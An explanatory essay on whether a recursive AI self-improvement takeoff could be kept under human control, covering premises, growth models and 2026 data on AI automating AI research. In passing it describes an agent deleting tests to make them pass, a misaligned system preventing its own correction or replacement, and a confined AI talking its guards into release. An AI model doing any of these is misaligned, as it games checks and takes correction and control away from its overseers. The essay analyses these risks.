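# Can a recursive self-improvement takeoff be controlled by better design or better timing?

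## The argument and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. AI companies now plan for it. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance to AI research with no people involved by the end of 2028.

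Some people who expect a recursive self-improvement takeoff also argue that nobody could control it. In their view, neither careful design of the first systems nor any choice about when to start, slow down or pause would keep later systems answerable to people. The argument has several parts, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

### What it would mean for AI to build AI

Present AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers. Training software, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. It gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Training requires compute, the computing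 power used to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits significant recent gains to systems that use more compute after training, on intermediate steps before they give a final answer.

Developers therefore choose a training process and then have to test the resulting system to find out what it is like. They also improve the process by testing. A researcher with an idea for better data or a better network tries it on a small model, measures the result, and tries it at a larger scale if it helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, monitoring training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

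AI takes over this work gradually. At Anthropic, people wrote all the code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots. From 2025 they used agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to edit whole files. By mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. The remaining step would be for agents to build and train the next model. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. People were still better at choosing which problems were worth working on.

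A successor is a system that an earlier system wholly or partly designed or trained, and the generation time is the time from one system to the next. These definitions do not require a program to rewrite its own code. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a self-improvement loop that may include AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres. They also warn against treating evidence that AI helps with research as evidence of this loop. Programmers may work several times faster with AI, but if scarce chips still delay the experiments, the next system will arrive hardly any sooner.

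A definition can also make recursive self-improvement look impossible. The programmer Matt Mahoney proposed that a program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it, increases while it runs in isolation. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that a machine could invent powerful technologies without meeting that definition, so the proof has little bearing on the real world. His own definition of self-improvement includes anything that adds to the problem-solving ability of an AI or a population of AIs, including a better chip factory or money to rent more servers.

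The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. A takeoff does not have to be an explosion. If each round took as long as the last, or longer because the easy discoveries had already been made, AI could still end up far ahead of people, but later.

### Control and alignment

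Control here means people's continuing ability to notice what AI systems do, correct them and stop them. An AI system is aligned if it has the aims and conduct its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Control and alignment can each exist without the other.

Whether an AI system is aligned is separate from whether people control it. A coding agent might learn in training to make tests pass by any means, including deleting them. It is misaligned, but people control it because it runs on a computer with no network connection, a reviewer reads every change before it takes effect, and an operator can end the run at any moment. Many generations later, a system might run a country's power grid just as its developers would wish. This system is aligned, but nobody controls it, because no engineer can follow its decisions and switching it off would black out the hospitals. If its successor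 had slightly different aims, people might not notice, and could do little if they did.

Anyone who predicts disaster has to show that both alignment and human control would fail. An uncontrolled takeoff need not cause harm if the systems keep the aims their developers intended, and a misaligned system does limited harm while people can still retrain it.

### From Good's condition to Yudkowsky's inference

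The idea is older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) traces it to John von Neumann, who said in 1949 that above a certain complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves, and that this could become explosive. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

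In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argues that because designing machines is such an activity, the machine could design better ones, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would need to invent nothing more. He adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. As an article in Gizmodo points out, people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. Yudkowsky's 2013 quotation stops just before it. People who quote the passage also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

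Good's condition is partly circular. It relies on the machine to explain how people can control it, but people can trust the explanation only if the machine is already honest and willing, which is much of what control was meant to ensure. By 1970 Good was more worried about this. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes his warning that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick ones who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation".

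Yudkowsky argued that if recursive self-improvement can be fast by human standards, plans that rely on people reacting to AI systems, and restraining or punishing them, will probably fail in the long run. The outcome could then depend mostly on what the first strongly self-improving AI prefers.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates why reaction time matters. As the team drew out a control rod, the neutron count began to double every two minutes, and they shut the reactor down after twenty-eight. They had that much time because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had multiplied at the same rate on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken about a second and a half. Fermi understood uranium well enough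 to know this beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a comparable understanding of how thinking programs improve. He offered the reactor as a simple starting case, not as proof by analogy. The AI case is harder in one respect, because an AI might resist attempts to control it and uranium does not.

Despite this, Yudkowsky wrote in the same 2013 paper that it should be possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to build an AI that keeps its chosen preferences stable while it improves itself. If people will have no time to react, the design has to be right beforehand, which is a reason to work on design. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, likewise wrote that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. The argument needs more premises to show that nothing would help.

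### The five premises

Set out in full, it has five:

1. Improvement will outrun human reaction. Successors will arrive faster than people can study them and repair what they find wrong.
2. People will be unable to oversee the process. Oversight means checking what AI systems do, whether people do the checking or other AI systems do it and report to people.
3. Nobody can show beforehand that a design will keep its aims through many successors.
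4. Nobody could undo a failure. A misaligned system far more capable than people would be able to prevent its own correction or replacement.
5. Delay is either out of reach or of no use. Competitors will not wait, or the time they gain by waiting will not produce a solution.

From these it follows, supposedly, that neither better design nor better timing gives people control.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the premise about speed as the inequality $\tau_{\mathrm{AI}} < \tau_{\mathrm{response}}$, which means that the time between important changes in deployed AI is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. They add that the inequality does not by itself mean a loss of control, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a system back until the safeguards are ready. Slow improvement does not guarantee safety either,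 since people can fail to control a system that is not improving at all.

The premise about proof leaves a gap in the argument, because a design might keep its aims through a hundred successors even if nobody could prove in advance that it would. Engineers seldom have such proofs, and they judge aircraft safe to fly from tests, safety margins and the study of past crashes. Getting from "nobody can prove it" to "design does not give control" requires the further claim that evidence short of proof is not good enough here. The usual reason given is the fourth premise, that some failures cannot be undone. Aviation could learn from its crashes, but the lessons of an irreversible failure would come too late. Lermen gives a concrete version: developers today can revert to an earlier model, retrain the present one or pause, but with a strongly superhuman misaligned system it is not obvious that any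 of these options would remain. Much of the argument's strength depends on this premise, because if people could always go back, a mistake in the design would be serious but recoverable.

Delay raises a political question (would competitors wait?) and a technical one (would waiting help?). Pessimism about either is enough to support the premise that better timing cannot control a takeoff. But someone who thinks twenty more years of research would solve the problem, and doubts only that anyone will allow that much time, has conceded that design could work.

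The main reply to the argument is that people can do the safety research before the takeoff, or that AI can do it during the takeoff. If AI researchers are as fast as assumed, they could work on oversight as well as capability. Lermen doubts that research on the two would speed up equally, because a machine can score its own progress at coding or mathematics far more easily than its progress at honesty.

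### Three strengths of "cannot"

People who say that a takeoff cannot be controlled may mean quite different things:

- Control is impossible in principle. No method would work, however long people looked for one. To establish this would take something like a theorem or a physical limit.
- Control is infeasible with foreseeable methods. Nothing that researchers have or can now describe would do it. Experiments bear on this, for instance when a method of oversight works less well on more capable systems.
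- Control is unlikely under present competition. Adequate methods may exist, but companies and governments in a race will not take the time to use them. The evidence here is how they behave.

If control is impossible, the two weaker claims are also true, but they could be true even if control is possible. Suppose a safety test takes six months and catches every dangerous fault, while rival companies each release a new system every two months. A company that ran the test would fall three releases behind, so no company runs it, and dangerous faults get through every time. An observer would see only failures of control, even though the test works and a rule giving every company six months to run it would end the failures.

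The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a stronger claim than his argument supports. In a 1993 passage that lukeprog quotes, he calls the confinement of superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argues that over some years the prisoner would surely come up with advice that led to release. "Intrinsically" suggests that confinement is impractical in principle, but the story depends on masters who take the prisoner's advice, so it supports at most the claim that a prison with such guards would fail.

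People also make the same mistake in the other direction. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that stable preferences are possible in principle, but that is almost no evidence about whether companies in a race will achieve them. The right response also depends on which "cannot" is true. If competition is the obstacle, an agreement could remove it. If the methods haven't been found yet, somebody has to find them. If no method is possible, the only safe course is never to start recursive self-improvement.

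### Who holds the argument and who disputes it

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected what prominent people have said about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds. They found that almost everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon agrees that people could not keep control of it if they built it before solving alignment. They disagree about whether alignment will be solved in time.

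Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy are among the best-known people who expect control to fail. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls loss of control the default if people start a "full-throttle" recursion, which leaves open whether a slower one could be controlled. Few of them hold all five premises. Yudkowsky has grown much more pessimistic about design since 2013 and wrote a 2025 book on the subject with Nate Soares. He wants governments to shut down frontier development, which makes sense only if stopping is both possible and useful. Vinge comes closer to the full argument, since he also argued that competition made superhuman machines inevitable.

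Among the opponents, OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has bet that within five to ten years researchers will be able to read a network's internal workings well enough to diagnose its problems. Scientific American quotes Anthropic's view that an option to slow or pause AI development would let alignment research keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that work done today can improve the outcome and that people cannot leave every problem to future AI.

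Others doubt that a takeoff would be fast. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive even at improving its own tools.

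## How fast self-improvement could go

Engelbart's experience suggests that a feedback loop is not enough for an explosion. An explosion also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and how much harder the next has become. The claim that successors will arrive faster than people can study them depends on these two quantities, and economists have a simple model of both.

### Growth that feeds on itself

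Let $A$ stand for the capability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that the pace of progress depends only on the capability already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $r$ sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. With $r = 0$ there is no feedback, and $A$ grows in a straight line. With $r = 1/2$, doubling $A$ raises the pace by about 41%, and $A$ grows roughly as the square of time. With $r = 1$, doubling $A$ doubles the pace, so $A$ grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. With $r$ above 1, doubling $A$ more than doubles the pace. $A$ then follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

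Under this equation, each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. At $r = 1/2$, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and at $r = 1$, they all take the same time. At $r = 2$, each takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something will stop the process earlier. The equation could still describe a long period of growth before then, just as an exponential describes the growth of bacteria in a dish until the dish is full.

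### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

The value of $r$ depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that many models of self-improvement now borrow:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 1.6 times as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If $L$ stays constant, the growth rate of $A$ falls as the easy ideas run out. According to Jones, the human economy has avoided this slowdown only because the population kept growing, and the number of researchers grew with it.

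AI changes what $L$ depends on. Let $A$ now measure efficiency, the amount of research work AI does per unit of compute. A company with a fixed stock of compute $C$ then has $L = CA$ units of AI labour, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This has the same form as the first equation, with $k = \delta C^{\lambda}$ and $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth explodes when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by $2^{\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is only slightly larger than $\beta$, the singularity can be years away. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes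 a year, the singularity is almost eight years away.

Ord points out that this kind of explosion adds only labour, in the form of more and more copies of the same researcher. A real takeoff could also produce better researchers, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is over in six weeks, later ones come even faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months from the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases.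 The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson use the letter $r$ for something else, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's terms this is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. It passes 1 at the same point as the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$, where $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, so both tests agree on whether growth explodes. The advantage of the ratio is that researchers can estimate it from history, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson took the first five of these figures from the research group Epoch AI and worked out the last roughly themselves:

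| Field | Central estimate of $\lambda/\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward), data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The ranges are wide, running from 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition, the field closest to modern AI. These figures leave out gains from new AI capabilities, and after allowing for those, Eth and Davidson put the ratio for AI software at 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more chips every year while making this progress, and an explosion driven by software alone would happen without that growth. They give a 30% to 60% chance of such an explosion if AI automates all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

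Progress could still be fast with a ratio below 1. Suppose the ratio is 0.7 and software doubles in a month when automation is complete. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This slowdown counts as a fizzle by definition, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold within the year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the total rate of AI progress when they wrote, including gains from new chips. The improvement would also start from systems that can already do all AI research.

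Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to reducing everything to one number. Treating $A$ as only a quantity of labour implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computing students could equal Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks without increasing the workforce.

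Recent data suggest that capability is the easier condition to meet. Tadepalli estimates its returns at 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough. This estimate uses the length of the tasks that AI agents complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, and only efficiency fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability because it reflects how widely the published estimates disagree. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out the compute they would need for experiments and training successors. All these models also assume that AI systems will do the research they can do,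 although the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might not want to improve itself.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if every small gain fed back immediately. In practice, a better training method does nothing for AI research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord works out the consequences in a paper published in August 2026.

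Let $A_n$ be capability after $n$ rounds of improvement, $\Delta A_n$ the gain in each round, and $T_n$ the generation time of round $n$. If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible however large the gains are, since only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount. The same holds if generation time shrinks but never gets below some minimum. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions both hold:

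$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total stays finite. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. The condition on gains, which Ord calls boundlessness, requires only that the total gain has no ceiling, so gains that shrink every round can be enough. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

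Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp the boundary for a singularity is, and they also show how little that boundary has to do with danger. In the first, round $n$ takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$, which does not produce a singularity. In the second, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and only adds $1/n$ to $A$, which does. If both start at $A = 1$, then after four rounds, or about 25 months, capability in the first case has more than 600 digits. In the second it is about 3, and it takes about a century to reach infinity.

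Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, such gains soon run out. A better way to train a model takes months to show results, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. He therefore expects a takeoff to go through phases. Before the takeoff, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

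Accelerating progress does not by itself imply a singularity, though it is often read that way. If some measure of AI, $A$, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, it would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is very fast but finite at every date. The simple equation would instead suggest a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. This limitation applies to the estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ and to figures on acceleration inside AI companies. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

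### What a minimum generation time changes

The series of doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, who published it in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who improve computer chips and run on the chips they improve. Each doubling in chip speed makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months, because the researchers have to build and test each generation. The two versions then go like this:

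| Time from start | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times the start | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | | 512 times |

Nobody could tell the two apart for the first three years and nine months. Whether the difference matters for control depends on how long people need to study a new system and fix the problems they find.

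Suppose the team needs two months each round. With the three-month minimum, they always finish before the successor arrives, so time alone never stops them. Without a minimum, the fifth round takes six weeks and they fall behind. A team that needed only one week would fall behind three rounds later. The strongest form of the speed premise, that every fixed reaction time eventually proves too long, holds only if there is no minimum. Ord's theorem makes that form unlikely, because generation times would have to shrink towards zero.

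However, a weaker form of the premise is enough. If people need six months to study the first system, two successors arrive in that time and capability quadruples, so the minimum doesn't help. Ord makes a similar point with an even milder case, in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress. Whether people can keep up depends on how many weeks or months they have, which the mathematics of singularities does not determine.

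The example also assumes that studying a system always takes the same time. A system 512 times as capable as the first might take much longer to understand, and then people would fall behind even though the rounds never got shorter. But developers could set a minimum round length themselves by holding back every new system for a fixed period of review.

### Chips for experiments

If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments. Sceptics of a software explosion think this would stop the self-improvement loop, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas on large models. Others think good researchers can do more with fewer experiments.

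Economists frame this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping unless compute grows too. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that with $\sigma$ above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. With $\sigma$ below 1, $\beta$ would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

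Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. But the best models also grew enormously, and an experiment has to be near their size to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of raw compute, they got a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

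So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption may not fit even OpenAI, because Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

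Eth and Davidson list several ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs before running an experiment, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as the software that turns a model into an agent.

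These are good reasons to expect the limit to ease somewhat, but two of them have weaknesses that Eth and Davidson partly concede. If useful experiments have to keep up with the size of the best models, efficiency gains will make experiments bigger without increasing their number. Past researchers may also have found so many good algorithms because each new generation of chips let them work at a scale nobody had tried. With fixed chips, those easy discoveries would run out.

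The stock of chips could also grow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops: AI could improve software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. The last two are slower because they involve building things, which gives people more time to react. But because these loops could increase the supply of compute, a shortage may only postpone an explosion.

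### The time that training and testing take

Training a leading model can occupy a large data centre for months, which looks like the kind of minimum Ord has in mind. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut the next run to a third of the length and leave a tenfold gain for training a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, the total stays under eight months however many runs there are, and if each takes 90% as long, it stays under twenty.

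The totals depend heavily on that percentage. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If every round shortened training by only that much, the same sum would be 200 months, or nearly seventeen years. This was one result from an early system, so later rounds could gain far more, but the range from eight months to seventeen years fairly reflects how uncertain the estimate is. The gains also may not continue. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, points out that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

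In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), the pharmaceutical researcher Hendrik Luuk argues more generally that intelligence cannot speed up a test. In his simulations, an agent looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses, but its tests take just as long. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. The agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to find every improvement when each test took 100 units, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 units when each test took one, as in digital work.

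The model doesn't account for a clever researcher's ability to invent a quicker test or learn more from one result. Its limit also depends on the agent chosen for comparison, and is a factor of about a thousand against one that almost always guesses. But the dependence on test time is convincing, and it separates two claims that people often conflate, that AI will speed up AI research and that it will speed up all science. An AI that designs new medicines has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, while one that improves AI works almost entirely on computers, where Luuk himself says the limit is weaker. AI research could therefore advance much faster than any other science.

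### Gradual progress, harder ideas and ceilings

In their 2008 debate, Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky and argued that progress comes mostly from a great many small improvements, which arise all over the economy and spread through trade and imitation. A project that improves only itself has to compete with a world that is also improving, and it misses what it could learn from that world. On this view, no single AI would get far ahead of all the others, and a badly behaved one would face rivals nearly as capable as itself, along with the laws and markets they all depend on.

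This is an argument about how widely progress is shared, though people often mistake it for an argument that progress will be slow. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, Hanson looked at how growth changed when people took up farming and then industry. If machine intelligence brought a change of similar size, he wrote, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling every week to every month. In that world, people who took three months to assess a new system would be no better off even if many companies had built it together. Hanson's case counts against a takeover by one system, but it does little to show that progress would be slow.

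In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, that any one part of the process can hold up the rest, and that an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating for a very long time. The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014, doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

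That history can also support the other side. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced around five doublings of density, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Davidson's estimates for computer hardware are similar, at about 5 and 7, though he thinks they may be too high because larger factories and practice on the production line also helped. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough for $\beta$ to exceed $\lambda$, and for chips they were not.

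Thorstad has a stronger case about how long growth can last. Every estimate of the ratio comes from past data, and the ratio may not stay constant. Eth and Davidson accept that it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Progress would start to slow once the ratio fell below 1, and the historical figures do not show when that would happen.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), the information scientist Sebastian Benthall looked for such a limit in self-modification. He modelled an AI as an agent that predicts the world by updating its beliefs with the rules of probability, and argued that rewriting its own code can improve its predictions only so far. Once it reasons as well as possible from its data, further rewrites don't help, because no reasoning can extract information the data do not contain. Benthall concluded that fear of an AI making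 itself superintelligent was misplaced and that policy should focus on who can collect and store data.

The limit is real, but it applies to a program that can work only on its own code, and AI systems that do research can also run experiments and collect data. Benthall's argument also doesn't establish how high the limit is, and a limit far above human ability would not be reassuring. Eth and Davidson give a rough reason to think there is plenty of room for improvement. They estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first thirty years, while the largest AI training runs by early 2025 used close to $10^{26}$. If those figures are about right, a person learns with a hundredth of the computation, and AI training could become a hundred times more efficient just by matching human learning.

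In the example with three-month rounds, a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would start to limit progress only after more than five years. If people lost control when systems were 30 times as capable as at the start, that would happen more than a year before the ceiling had any effect. A ceiling at three times the starting level would prevent that loss of control. Ord's list of possible limits includes some that might be that low: training data may lack what certain skills require, the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm, and the AI that starts the process may have flaws that its successors cannot overcome. Nobody has worked out where any of these limits lies.

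## How much of AI research AI does now

Models of an intelligence explosion start from the point where AI does all, or nearly all, of AI research. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures relevant to how close they are to that point. Most of these figures measure the amount of work done, such as lines of code or the time agents spend on tasks. A few measure how fast AI models are improving, which matters more for the speed premise.

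### Code and engineering

By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. The amount of code each engineer added barely changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much per day as in 2024.

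Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When code takes less effort to produce, people also use it for less important things. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this as work that would not have been done without AI, so the estimate does not represent four years of labor saved. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

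Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, estimated how an eightfold increase in code affects research output. If the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

Researchers' own estimates are larger. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one natural reading of the claim, which is that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Redwood, which does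 AI safety research, considers the claim very unlikely to be true in this sense.

Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. In a survey METR published in May, respondents reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR (2026) called an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

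By February, METR (2026) had found that randomised trials, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, no longer worked well for measuring how useful AI is. Developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Leaving those tasks out probably makes AI look less useful than it is.

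Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Kahn describes this as research output, but the figure measures only how much work agents did, and some of that work may have produced nothing useful. The median researcher spent over $600 a day running agents, and the heaviest users spent more than $7,000.

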